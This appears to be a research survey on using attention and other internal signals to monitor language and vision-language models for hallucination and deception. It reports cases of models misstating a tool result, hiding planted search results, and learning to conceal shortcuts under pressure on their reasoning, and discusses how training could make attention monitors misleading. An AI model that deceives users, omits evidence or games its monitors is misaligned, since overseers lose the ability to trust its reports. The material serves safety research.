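Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether particular heads help cause the deceptive sentences. They ran the model on a deceptive sentence and replaced the outputs of selected heads with those heads' outputs on an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They chose the heads using the card game and used the same ones in the other settings. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total.

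Replacing the selected heads' outputs with honest ones reduced the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 46% to 75% in new card games and by 31% to 77% in the other settings. Replacing the outputs of the same number of random heads reduced it by 3% to 29% in the other settings. A stricter control replaced the selected heads' outputs with outputs from deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning. For three models, this reduced the probability by 19% to 21% in the other settings, well below the effect of honest outputs. For GPT-OSS, the reductions were 69% with deceptive outputs and 77% with honest ones, so most of the effect in that model seems to come from disturbing the heads, regardless of whether the new outputs are honest.

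The measure also covers only one exact sentence, and a model could still deceive in different words. When the researchers pushed the selected heads towards their honest outputs for the first 50 tokens in a behavioural test on the smaller Qwen model, the deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. As in the experiments with instructed lies, they changed the heads' outputs and not the attention weights, so the weights may look ordinary during a deception.

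### A tool result that the model misreported

Developers can examine misreports in more capable models because they have access to the internals. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes such a case. During automated tests, the model sometimes misstated a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one example, it had to report the result of a program. The tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

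This looks like a lie about a source, and the first internal evidence supported that reading. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features. Researchers interpret each feature by examining the texts that activate it most. Features related to bugs and deception were active in this conversation.

The researchers then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence each other and the model's next word. Attention to the tool result promoted 492. The model also attended back to the description of the program in the user's message, where it had computed 491 before calling the tool, and this had the stronger effect. Anthropic concluded that the model substituted its own earlier answer without intending to deceive.

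Attention was part of this explanation, but attention weights alone would not have been enough to provide it. They could have shown that the model attended to both the tool result and the user's message, but an honest model might do the same. The graph showed what information each route carried ("ends in 92" or "ends in 91") and how strongly it affected the answer.

The deception-related features were active on tokens after the model wrote 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe hidden states in words. Its description of the token after "491" included a statement that the assistant was about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, the simulated user asked whether the output was really 491. Anthropic takes this to mean the model recognised the discrepancy after it wrote the wrong number.

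These signals came after the number, so they cannot have caused it. They also might not mean the model recognized its own deceit, since a model reading the same conversation between other people could register the same mismatch. A monitor that looked for deception features anywhere in the response would have classified this case as a lie, although the graph suggests it began as a substitution.

### Search results that the model left out

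Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 describes an omission by a partly trained version of the model. While talking to an automated tester, the model searched the web for recent progress in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The tester supplied fake news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model knew the user would not see the search results. It left out the reports, wrote that, "looking at recent developments", the field was making progress, and gave a cheerful summary based on its prior knowledge.

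The evidence came from a sparse autoencoder with about three million features. Prompt injections are instructions or false content planted in a model's input to manipulate it, and a feature related to them was active on the search results. A feature for ignoring prompt injections became active before the model began its reply and stayed active during it. Features the researchers interpreted as "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active. Anthropic concluded that the model had identified the results as planted and had represented its silence about them as concealment. The likely cause was training that taught it to ignore suspicious tool outputs.

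This is stronger evidence of deliberate omission than the tool result case, because some of the signals came before the reply. But the news reports were fake, so the model may have left them out because it didn't believe them. It was misleading to suggest that its summary came from the search, which resembles falsely claiming to have looked at a picture again.

The researchers also had the model continue the conversation as the user or write an analysis of it. In 12 of 30 such texts, the model wrote that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive. These texts show how the model evaluates the finished conversation, but not what happened while it wrote the reply.

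In a second case, the tester made a formatting error, so the model saw two versions of a file, one with harmless tips and one with instructions for escaping its restrictions. The model told the user only about the harmless version. Anthropic reports the feature evidence only for the search case and doesn't report analyzing attention in either case.

Attention might have helped with the search case in a limited way. The model had to process the news reports to identify them as planted, so some tokens must have attended to them. When the model then wrote its summary from memory, it probably attended little to the reports. A detector such as Lookback Lens might have correctly flagged the summary as unsupported by the search results. But it could have raised the same flag if the model had overlooked the reports, or if the search had returned nothing useful and the model had made something up.

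### What would show intent

*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and notes that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. One of its criteria for belief is that the model performs well on training data that it could not have learned without taking in the fact. This works for facts like the capital of Australia, but not for a surveyor's report that the model has just received. A monitor would have to find out what the model represents about the report while the model is reading and writing.

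In the example of the leaking roof, a monitor could decode the hidden states at the sentence about the roof and at the start of the summary's claim that the roof is sound. The decoded content should be something like "sound" if the model misread the sentence, and "leaks" if it lied. This requires a method that reads the content itself. A general signal of truthfulness may not be enough, because *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that some false answers follow much the same internal process as correct ones.

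A mismatch between the decoded content and the output would be necessary to show a lie, but not sufficient. In the tool-result case, the model represented "ends in 92" and wrote 491, but the number seems to have come from a competition between two answers. To infer intent, the monitor would also need evidence that the model represented its statement as false before or while making it, and that this representation affected what it wrote. One test would be to suppress the features for concealment and see whether the model then reports the source correctly. Anthropic describes no such test for the omitted search results.

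It is also uncertain whether all lies share a signal that a monitor could learn. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case as a model with a single feature that must be active whenever it deceives, and the opposite extreme as a model that only looks up stored responses in a table. The second model could give false answers without any internal state that marks them as false, so an overseer could catch them only by other means, such as knowing the correct answer.

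A score like AT2 could still help by finding the line about the leak, as with distorted claims in summaries. Evidence of a lie would then have to come from what the model represents at that line and whether changing that representation changes the summary.

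## Would the monitor still work if a model were trained to satisfy it?

The detectors in the earlier sections read attention from models that nobody had trained to score well on them. If developers reward a model for attending to its source, its score may rise even if its words depend no more on the source than before. One reason is that training can change a head's value vectors along with its attention weights. Suppose a head puts 0.20 of its weight on the image, and the image's value vectors all have length 1 and point the same way. The image then contributes a vector of length 0.20 to the head's output. If training raises the weight to 0.60 and shrinks the value vectors to a third of their length, the image's share of attention triples but its contribution stays the same.

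The 2019 experiments on alternative weights suggest that a model could change its attention substantially to satisfy the monitor while barely changing its output, since very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. Extra attention can also improve a model's answers, as in VisualSwap, where doubling it recovered part of the lost accuracy. The outcome probably depends on how strongly developers optimize for the monitor's score. Using the score to choose among finished outputs is the weakest form of optimization, and training on it is the strongest.

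### Choosing among outputs

Chuang and colleagues used their detector, Lookback Lens, to guide the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 as it wrote. The model produced eight candidates for the next eight tokens, the detector scored each one, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one. They trained the detector on one set of news summaries and tested it on another, XSum. Summaries with hallucinations fell from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. On questions with source documents, correct answers rose from 71.2% to 74.2%.

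GPT-4o judged the summaries and a program compared the answers with known ones, so these gains don't depend on the detector's scores. An entailment model with about 700 times as much training data did equally well. Choosing by hidden states did not improve the summaries.

Even this mild pressure makes the scores misleading. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its real support and an unrelated scoring error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of eight candidates will score about 2.0 above the average, but only half of that will be real support. A threshold that worked on ordinary text would therefore let too many errors through. The 414 summaries that were still wrong consist of pieces that the detector scored above seven alternatives, so the detector is presumably poor at finding their errors. But the model hasn't changed, and the problem disappears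 when the selection stops.

*Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to images. While the model works on a question, candidate answers score higher if they attend to the image more than the first attempt did. The researchers call this a "lightweight visual-engagement proxy". They combine it with a second score that compares how likely an answer is with and without the image, which is closer to a causal test.

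### Editing attention as the model writes

Software can also change the attention weights directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, first tried a crude version of this on LLaMA-2. In every head, they added a bonus to the attention scores before the softmax, with the largest bonus for the first token and smaller ones for later tokens. A weak bonus raised the overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries from 0.240 to 0.242, but a bonus five times as strong cut it to 0.083.

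Under their formula, the strong bonus multiplies the first token's weight by about 148 before rescaling, but the tenth token's by only 1.65, so most of the extra attention goes to a few tokens at the start. If those tokens count as part of the source, a lookback ratio would look excellent even as the summaries got much worse.

Their full method, GAME, uses a classifier like Lookback Lens to score each short piece of text. If the score is too low, GAME works out for each head whether more or less attention to the source would raise it, edits the heads accordingly, and has the model write the piece again. With GAME, the number of XSum summaries with hallucinations fell from 510 to 410 out of 1,000. Selection did about as well but needed far more computation.

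Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, applied a similar method, AIR, to pictures. They switched off heads one at a time to find the 20 that contributed most to invented words. When one of these heads attends too much to text, AIR multiplies its weights on text by 0.1 and its weights on the image by 3.5. A further step evens out the attention. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 51.8% to 28.8%, and the score on a general test of visual skills rose from 27.6 to 32.0. Most of the improvement came from reweighting the text and the image, which alone achieved 32.1% and 30.5.

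These results are good evidence that attention contributes to hallucination, because neither GPT-4o nor the CHAIR labels take attention into account. But the edited weights no longer show what the model would have done without the edit. Suppose a head gives the image 0.20 of its weight at one word and 0.05 at another, and text gets the rest. After AIR's multiplication, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1, the image shares are 0.90 and 0.65. A monitor that flags shares below 0.15 would flag the second word before the edit but neither word after it.

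A new threshold would solve this if every word received the same edit, because the two words still rank in the same order. But GAME edits only the pieces with low scores, so an edited piece can end up scoring higher than one that needed no editing. The classifier that steers the edit also decides whether to accept the result, so a passing score shows only that the edit raised the score. A monitor could read the attention weights before the edit, but after the first edited layer, those weights are computed from hidden states that the edit has already changed.

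### Rewarding attention during training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025), an early attempt to include attention in the score, rewarded a model for accuracy, format, and still attending to the image late in its reasoning.

Later studies differ in which attention they reward. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, rewarded attention to the image as a whole. Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, rewarded attention to the annotated region that the question is about. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, rewarded attention to any non-white part of a physics diagram. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewarded attention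 at the words that a causal test shows to depend on the picture. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Each study used its own benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model | Without the attention reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 59.6 (before any of this training) | about 66 |
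| Lilienthal and colleagues | Molmo2-O, 7 billion | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Lilienthal and colleagues | Gemma 4 E2B | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| *Faithful-MR1* | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 47.9 | 51.3 |

Rewarding attention to the whole image barely changed scores on the six benchmarks, which moved by between −0.9 and +1.6 points. When Tian and colleagues instead interrupted the model's reasoning with short claims about the picture and rewarded it for judging them correctly, average accuracy rose to 56.0%. They suggest that attention doesn't show whether a model is using what it attends to, and that more attention isn't always better. In their models, the share of attention that goes to the image normally lies between 0 and 0.3, and raising it without limit may disrupt what the model has learned.

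Ou and colleagues report the most surprising gain, because they rewarded only attention and format, not correct answers. They measured attention at the 30% of tokens where the model was least certain. Better visual focus may not explain all of the gain, though. More than a third of it comes from one set of maths problems, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.5%. On V\* Bench, which tests fine details in photographs, accuracy rose only from 81.2% to 82.2%. They also compared the trained model with the model before training, so practice with the answer format could have helped.

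Lilienthal and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the true outline of the diagram with random patches, so the model earned reward for attending to arbitrary places. Over three sets of physics problems, Molmo scored between 11.4% and 12.1% with random patches and 11.5% with the real outline. The differences in the table are no larger than the variation between training runs. The reward still changed the model's attention, which became more concentrated for 71% of the questions. When the researchers added random noise to the attention map before scoring it, accuracy fell to between 4.8% and 6.6%, well below the 10.7% without any attention reward. The reward therefore has to be based on the model's real attention, but it doesn't seem to matter whether that attention falls on the diagram. Lilienthal and colleagues warn against reading the resulting maps as faithful explanations.

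*Faithful-MR1* ties the reward more closely to influence. It covers the annotated evidence in the image, runs the model again on the same answer, and finds the words whose predictions change. A correct answer earns a bonus if these words attend to the image more than twice as much as the other words do. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 3.4 points, but it also includes an earlier stage that trains a special token to attend to the evidence, so the bonus may not account for the whole gain. The bonus also still rewards attention. If both groups of words start with a 0.10 share of their attention on the image, the model can meet the threshold by lowering the share at the other words to 0.04, without drawing more on the image anywhere.

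Researchers have also deliberately trained models to give misleading attention maps while keeping their accuracy.

### A parallel from written reasoning

Developers have seen a related problem in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. Over the run, terms related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

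Hiding the use of an image from an attention monitor should be harder than leaving a shortcut out of written reasoning. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, but it can't use an image unless some head attends to the image tokens, either at the current word or at an earlier one. However, a head can attend to an image and pass on nothing useful, so, as with written reasoning, training could still produce a misleading record, in this case by making the model appear to look at the image more than it does.

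The incentives may also differ. In Google's run, shortcuts presumably still earned reward, so the model gained by taking them without disclosing it. But attending to a picture can help a model answer correctly, and when it does, rewarding attention and rewarding accuracy would encourage the same behavior.

The experiments show that rewarding a model for its attention patterns can change them without reliably improving accuracy, and that rewarding attention to random regions can work as well as rewarding attention to real content. These results suggest that a hallucination detector would miss more errors after such training, but this is an inference. Testing it would require measuring the detector's AUROC on the same kind of pictures before and after the training.

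### Keeping the monitor useful

The obvious safeguard is to keep the monitor out of training. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, states a general rule that AI developers should train on the result, never on the method used to detect misbehaviour. Following this rule can mean giving up some gains, since OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that including a monitor of written reasoning in the reward can improve a model when optimization pressure is light. For pictures, little may be lost, because the reward for judging claims correctly worked much better than the reward for attention, without making attention a training target.

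Developers can also train on a monitor without meaning to. If they train eight versions of a model and release the one with the best attention scores, they are selecting for models that satisfy the monitor, just as Lookback Lens selects among eight candidates. Filtering training data with the monitor has the same effect. Rewarding one attention measure and monitoring another offers limited protection, because many of the measures are correlated.

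Training changes a model's attention even when attention isn't rewarded. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) shows that ordinary rewards for a model's output indirectly affect its visual attention, because attention influences the words it produces. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained VLM agents in four environments and found that attention to the image rose along with accuracy on questions about what the image showed. The direction of these changes is hard to predict. When Lilienthal and colleagues rewarded only format and correct answers, accuracy rose in both of their models, but attention became more concentrated in Gemma and more spread out in Molmo. A monitor that treats scattered attention as a warning sign would have become less likely to flag Gemma and more likely to flag Molmo.

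Developers therefore need to recheck the monitor after every update, using labelled examples not used in training. Checks with few examples will miss moderate declines in the monitor's performance. With 200 correct and 200 invented words, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall of less than about 0.06 between two separate checks could be due to chance.

Causal tests can confirm individual flags, but if training has inflated attention to the image, the main problem will be the errors that the monitor no longer flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are invented with no basis in the picture, and the monitor flags 20 of them and nothing else. Causal tests would confirm all 20 flags, so the monitor would appear to make no mistakes. Testing a random 100 of the 980 unflagged claims should reveal about eight inventions that the monitor missed. Misreadings, such as a cloth described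 as a bowl, would still pass the causal tests.

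## How does attention compare with other ways of checking a description?

A misreading, such as describing a folded cloth as a bowl, can pass both an attention check and a causal test. A second model that checks the description against the picture might detect the mistake, but that check can't show whether a correct description came from the picture or from a guess. The table compares attention with five alternatives. "Internals" means the values inside the model, and a "run" is one pass of a model over the input and the description.

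| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Extra computation | Errors it can catch that attention misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Where the model draws information from | Internals | Less than one run | – |
| Probe on hidden states | Whether the hidden states resemble those that accompany errors | Internals and labelled examples | Almost none | Some misreadings |
| Comparing words with patches | Whether any image patch represents the word | Internals | Little | Objects named from patches that represent something else |
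| Repeated samples | How consistently the model makes the claim | Ability to ask again | One response per sample | Unstable guesses and misreadings |
| Changing the input | Whether the claim depends on the input | Ability to edit the input and ask again | At least one run per claim | Guesses made while attending to the input |
| Independent checker | Whether the claim agrees with the source | The source and the description | At least one run of another model | Misreadings, distortions and lies |

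### Getting hold of the weights

People who use a closed model through an app or API receive its text and sometimes its word probabilities, but not its attention weights or hidden states, so only the company that runs the model can apply the first three methods. A customer who doubts a model's summary of a contract can ask for a new summary, edit the contract and see how the summary changes, or ask another model to compare the summary with the contract.

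Even the company may not have the attention weights stored. Standard attention code writes full tables of scores and weights, covering every pair of tokens, to memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a faster method that produces exactly the same output without storing these tables. The method processes the tokens in blocks, as *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) also describes. With 10,000 tokens, the full table for one head has 100 million entries, so storing the tables for 1,024 heads would take about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

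A monitor doesn't need the full tables, though. FlashAttention keeps the logarithm of the softmax total for each token, and a monitor can use it to recover any single weight:

weight = exp(score − log of the total)

In the "kettle" example from the first section, the exponentials added up to 11.11, whose logarithm is 2.408. A score of 2 therefore gives a weight of e^(2 − 2.408), or about 0.67, as before. The weights for one word across all 1,024 heads would fill about 20 megabytes. Like AT2, the monitor has to recompute these weights, so monitoring a model that uses fast attention code takes more computation but is still possible.

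### What hidden states add

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a patch, while the hidden state also contains what the head took from it. A probe that reads the hidden state can therefore detect some misreadings that leave attention unchanged. This may help explain why the hidden-state probe in the fifth section predicted correctness much better than attention maps did. Running a probe takes a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that work in real time and at scale, although they detect models gaming their training rewards, not false descriptions.

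Labelling takes the most work. Someone has to collect descriptions, mark the errors, and repeat both steps when the model or the kind of input changes. Methods that skip labelling are usually less accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), individual neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

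A probe also gives only a score, so it can mark "bowl" as suspicious without showing which part of the picture to check, whereas attention at least suggests where to look.

### Matching words to patches

The logit lens can point to a place in an image and suggest what the model represents there. As the fifth section described, it exposed invented objects because the patches the model attended to decoded to other words. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also detects other kinds of error, using short answers to questions about pictures, with 250 test questions in each of seven categories.

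The logit lens did little better than chance on attributes, comparisons and spatial relations. Suppose a model says that a person's hair is green when only the jacket is. Some patch will decode to "green", so the answer passes, because the lens cannot connect the colour to the hair. Phrases such as "Melrose Ave." are also difficult, because the lens looks up one token at a time.

Their remedy, ContextualLens, compares hidden states directly. It averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer, computes the cosine similarity between that average and each image patch's hidden state, and takes the highest value. By that layer, the hidden state for "green" also contains information about the hair, so it should match the jacket less well. The table gives average precision for Qwen2-VL with seven billion parameters. The chance level differs between categories.

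| Category | Chance | Logit lens | Word probabilities | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attributes | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Counts | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Surroundings | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the picture | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

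ContextualLens outperformed the logit lens in every category, but its lead over word probabilities, which require no extra computation, is less reliable. On the study's other model, which also has seven billion parameters, word probabilities were clearly better for text (0.856 against 0.772) and for counts, and ContextualLens's lead on attributes shrank to half a point. ContextualLens does poorly on counts because no single image patch looks like a number. When Phukan and colleagues scored "3" and "2" as answers to how many people were in one picture, the similarities were 0.891 and 0.892.

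The method is described as training-free, but its layers were chosen using labelled questions. On one model, layers chosen using questions from the other categories worked nearly as well, except for text. A match between a word and an image patch is only a correlation, so a lucky guess about a visible object would pass the check.

Better lenses may help with models where the logit lens gives meaningful words only near the last layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a lens that estimates how hidden states at each layer affect later ones. In their preliminary tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, but they do not report trying it on image patches.

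### Translating hidden states into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural-language autoencoder, which produces whole passages and so can express claims that a single decoded word can't, such as "the roof leaks above the stairs". One copy of the model turns a hidden state into text, and a second copy predicts the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The text therefore has to carry information about the hidden state, but training doesn't directly reward it for being a faithful explanation. The method also takes much more compute than a probe, because a full copy of the model has to write a passage for every hidden state that the monitor examines.

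According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motivation for such tools is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Less informative reasoning is a bigger problem for detecting concealment than for detecting errors, since anyone with the source can check a summary without seeing the reasoning behind it.

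### Do the readouts beat reading the transcript?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared three tools that read hidden states with the simple alternative of giving a capable model only the conversation. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for surprising responses, mostly to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edits each prompt and has the model answer again, usually 30 times, to find out what caused the surprising response.

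In one of these cases, Gemma-3-27B gave a faulty explanation of a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including "max" and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but the model said 2 to 9. The input names had misled it. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

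The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the chance that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use a natural-language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

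None of the tools improved the predictor's performance for either of the two models, which had 8 and 27 billion parameters. On the larger model, varying the number of consultations and the amount of output changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The tools sometimes helped. For the script, one output read "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs left out the cause or were misleading. They usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see. The autoencoder's text stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect.

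These results are closely relevant to grounding, which also depends on whether changing the input would change the output. They suggest that a plausible readout of what a model represents is weak evidence of what its description depends on. Karvonen and colleagues, in a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive.

The results don't settle how useful attention is, because none of the three tools reads attention weights, the tests used text, and filters kept only behaviours with fairly clear causes. Attention records links between tokens, the kind of information the readouts lacked, and AT2 can use it to predict the effect of removing part of a source. Predicting the effect of an edit is harder. A model that traced the arithmetic in the script would also have to attend to "max" and "min", so high attention to them would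 not show that renaming them fixes the error.

The reading baseline is worth copying because most studies of image detectors compare attention with other internal signals, not with a capable model that looks at the picture and reads the description.

### Asking again

Repeating the question is a simple check that works on any model, because a model that invents a number plate may well invent a different one next time. If a model names a bowl in four of ten descriptions and a cloth in the other six, the disagreement reveals uncertainty that its attention patterns might not show, since the model could attend to the same image patches each time.

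The comparison works better with direct questions than with free descriptions. A real spoon at the edge of a picture may appear in only two of ten descriptions, but the other eight omit it without denying that it is there.

Agreement between responses can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In the script example, 26 of 30 responses were wrong about the range, so a monitor that accepted the majority answer would have approved the mistake. It would also miss the error if the model repeatedly described a four-eared rabbit as having two ears.

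### Changing the input

Renaming the variables showed that the answer depended on the wrong feature of the script, which repetition could not reveal. Outsiders can also run this kind of test by editing a document or picture and comparing the new answers with the old ones. But without access to word probabilities, they need several responses to each version because answers vary by chance.

A full investigation is expensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1.90 per behaviour to produce their evaluation data. This covered the AI agent and the models that screened and verified its work, but not running the model under study. Testing one known claim costs far less, but a long description can contain dozens of claims.

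*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* measures how much accuracy is lost by using a substitute that needs less computation. Its method, VSTREAM, works like AT2 but scores regions of a picture. Training takes about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. The table shows how well several methods predicted the effects of blocking picture regions in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and how long they took per ten tokens. A perfect prediction would score 1.

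| Method | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 0.024 |

Random scores do better than zero probably because hiding more of the picture has a larger effect, whichever regions are hidden. Average attention does only slightly better than random scores, while the trained version matches the gradient method in about a hundredth of the time. Results were similar in three other models with seven to nine billion parameters. However, the researchers trained the coefficients only on responses with correct final answers, so the scores don't show how well VSTREAM works on responses with wrong answers, which a monitor most needs to examine.

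### Bringing in a second model

An independent checker compares the finished text with the source, so it can catch a summary that says sales rose when they fell, regardless of the first model's attention patterns. It can also catch a lie without establishing intent. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it can't tell a grounded description from a lucky guess, and it can't verify a statement such as "I checked the figure again".

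A second model's verdict is only useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The counting tests in the first section suggest that many VLMs tend to assume the usual number, so a second VLM could easily confirm that the four-eared rabbit has two ears. Text is safer in this respect because the checker can compare sentences directly, but it can easily miss the relevant sentence in a long document.

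Asking a model to review its own answer doesn't seem to add inside knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models to predict how edits would change a model's behaviour. Each was as accurate at predicting the other's behaviour as the other was at predicting its own.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a set of descriptions mentions 1,000 objects, of which 50 are invented. A detector catches 80% of the invented objects and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones:

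- correct flags: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- false flags: 0.10 × 950 = 95
- share of flags that are correct: 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Seven flags in ten are wrong because real objects outnumber invented ones 19 to 1. This detector is also better than many of those in the earlier sections. If the scores for real and invented objects follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to catch 80% of invented objects while wrongly flagging 10% of real ones. With an AUROC of 0.85 and the same 10% rate, it would catch about 57% of invented objects, and only 23% of its flags would be correct.

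Lowering the false-flag rate greatly increases the share of flags that are correct. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. It caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and falsely flagged 1% of the rest. At those rates, about 80% of the flags in the object example would be correct. However, detecting misuse is a different problem from checking descriptions, and none of the attention detectors described here has shown such a low false-flag rate on new material.

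### Attention first, then a stronger test

An attention monitor with 70% of its flags wrong shouldn't be used to reject claims by itself, but it can select claims for a stronger test. In the example, that test would examine 135 objects instead of 1,000. If it correctly flags 90% of the invented objects it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, it leaves 36 correct flags and about five false ones, so 88% are correct. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated errors. If both make more errors on small or blurred objects, the result will be worse.

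The first stage can then be less strict. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95% of the inventions but flags 30% of the real objects. The second stage then examines about 333 objects and ends with 43 correct flags and 14 false ones. Whether catching seven more inventions is worth nearly 200 more tests and nine more false flags depends on how much harm a missed error does.

Attention can also select the evidence for the second stage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to keep only the highest-scoring passages for questions that require combining facts from two of several documents. The models answered better with the shortened text than with the full text, so the passages kept must often have been relevant. For pictures, a monitor could enlarge the highest-scoring region and show it to the checker. It would also show the whole image, because an invented object has no correct region to enlarge.

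The choice of a second test to use alongside attention should depend on what the user needs to know. Removing or editing the evidence shows whether the model used it, while a checker shows whether the claim is true. A radiologist might want both, because a report that correctly describes a normal heart is of little use if the model would have written the same thing without the X-ray.

The selected passage may not be the only relevant one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that the text that influenced a statement can differ from the text that supports it. If a model bases a correct claim on an ambiguous sentence on page 2 and the clear evidence is on page 9, a checker given only page 2 will reject the claim. The checker should search the rest of the document before it labels a claim unsupported.
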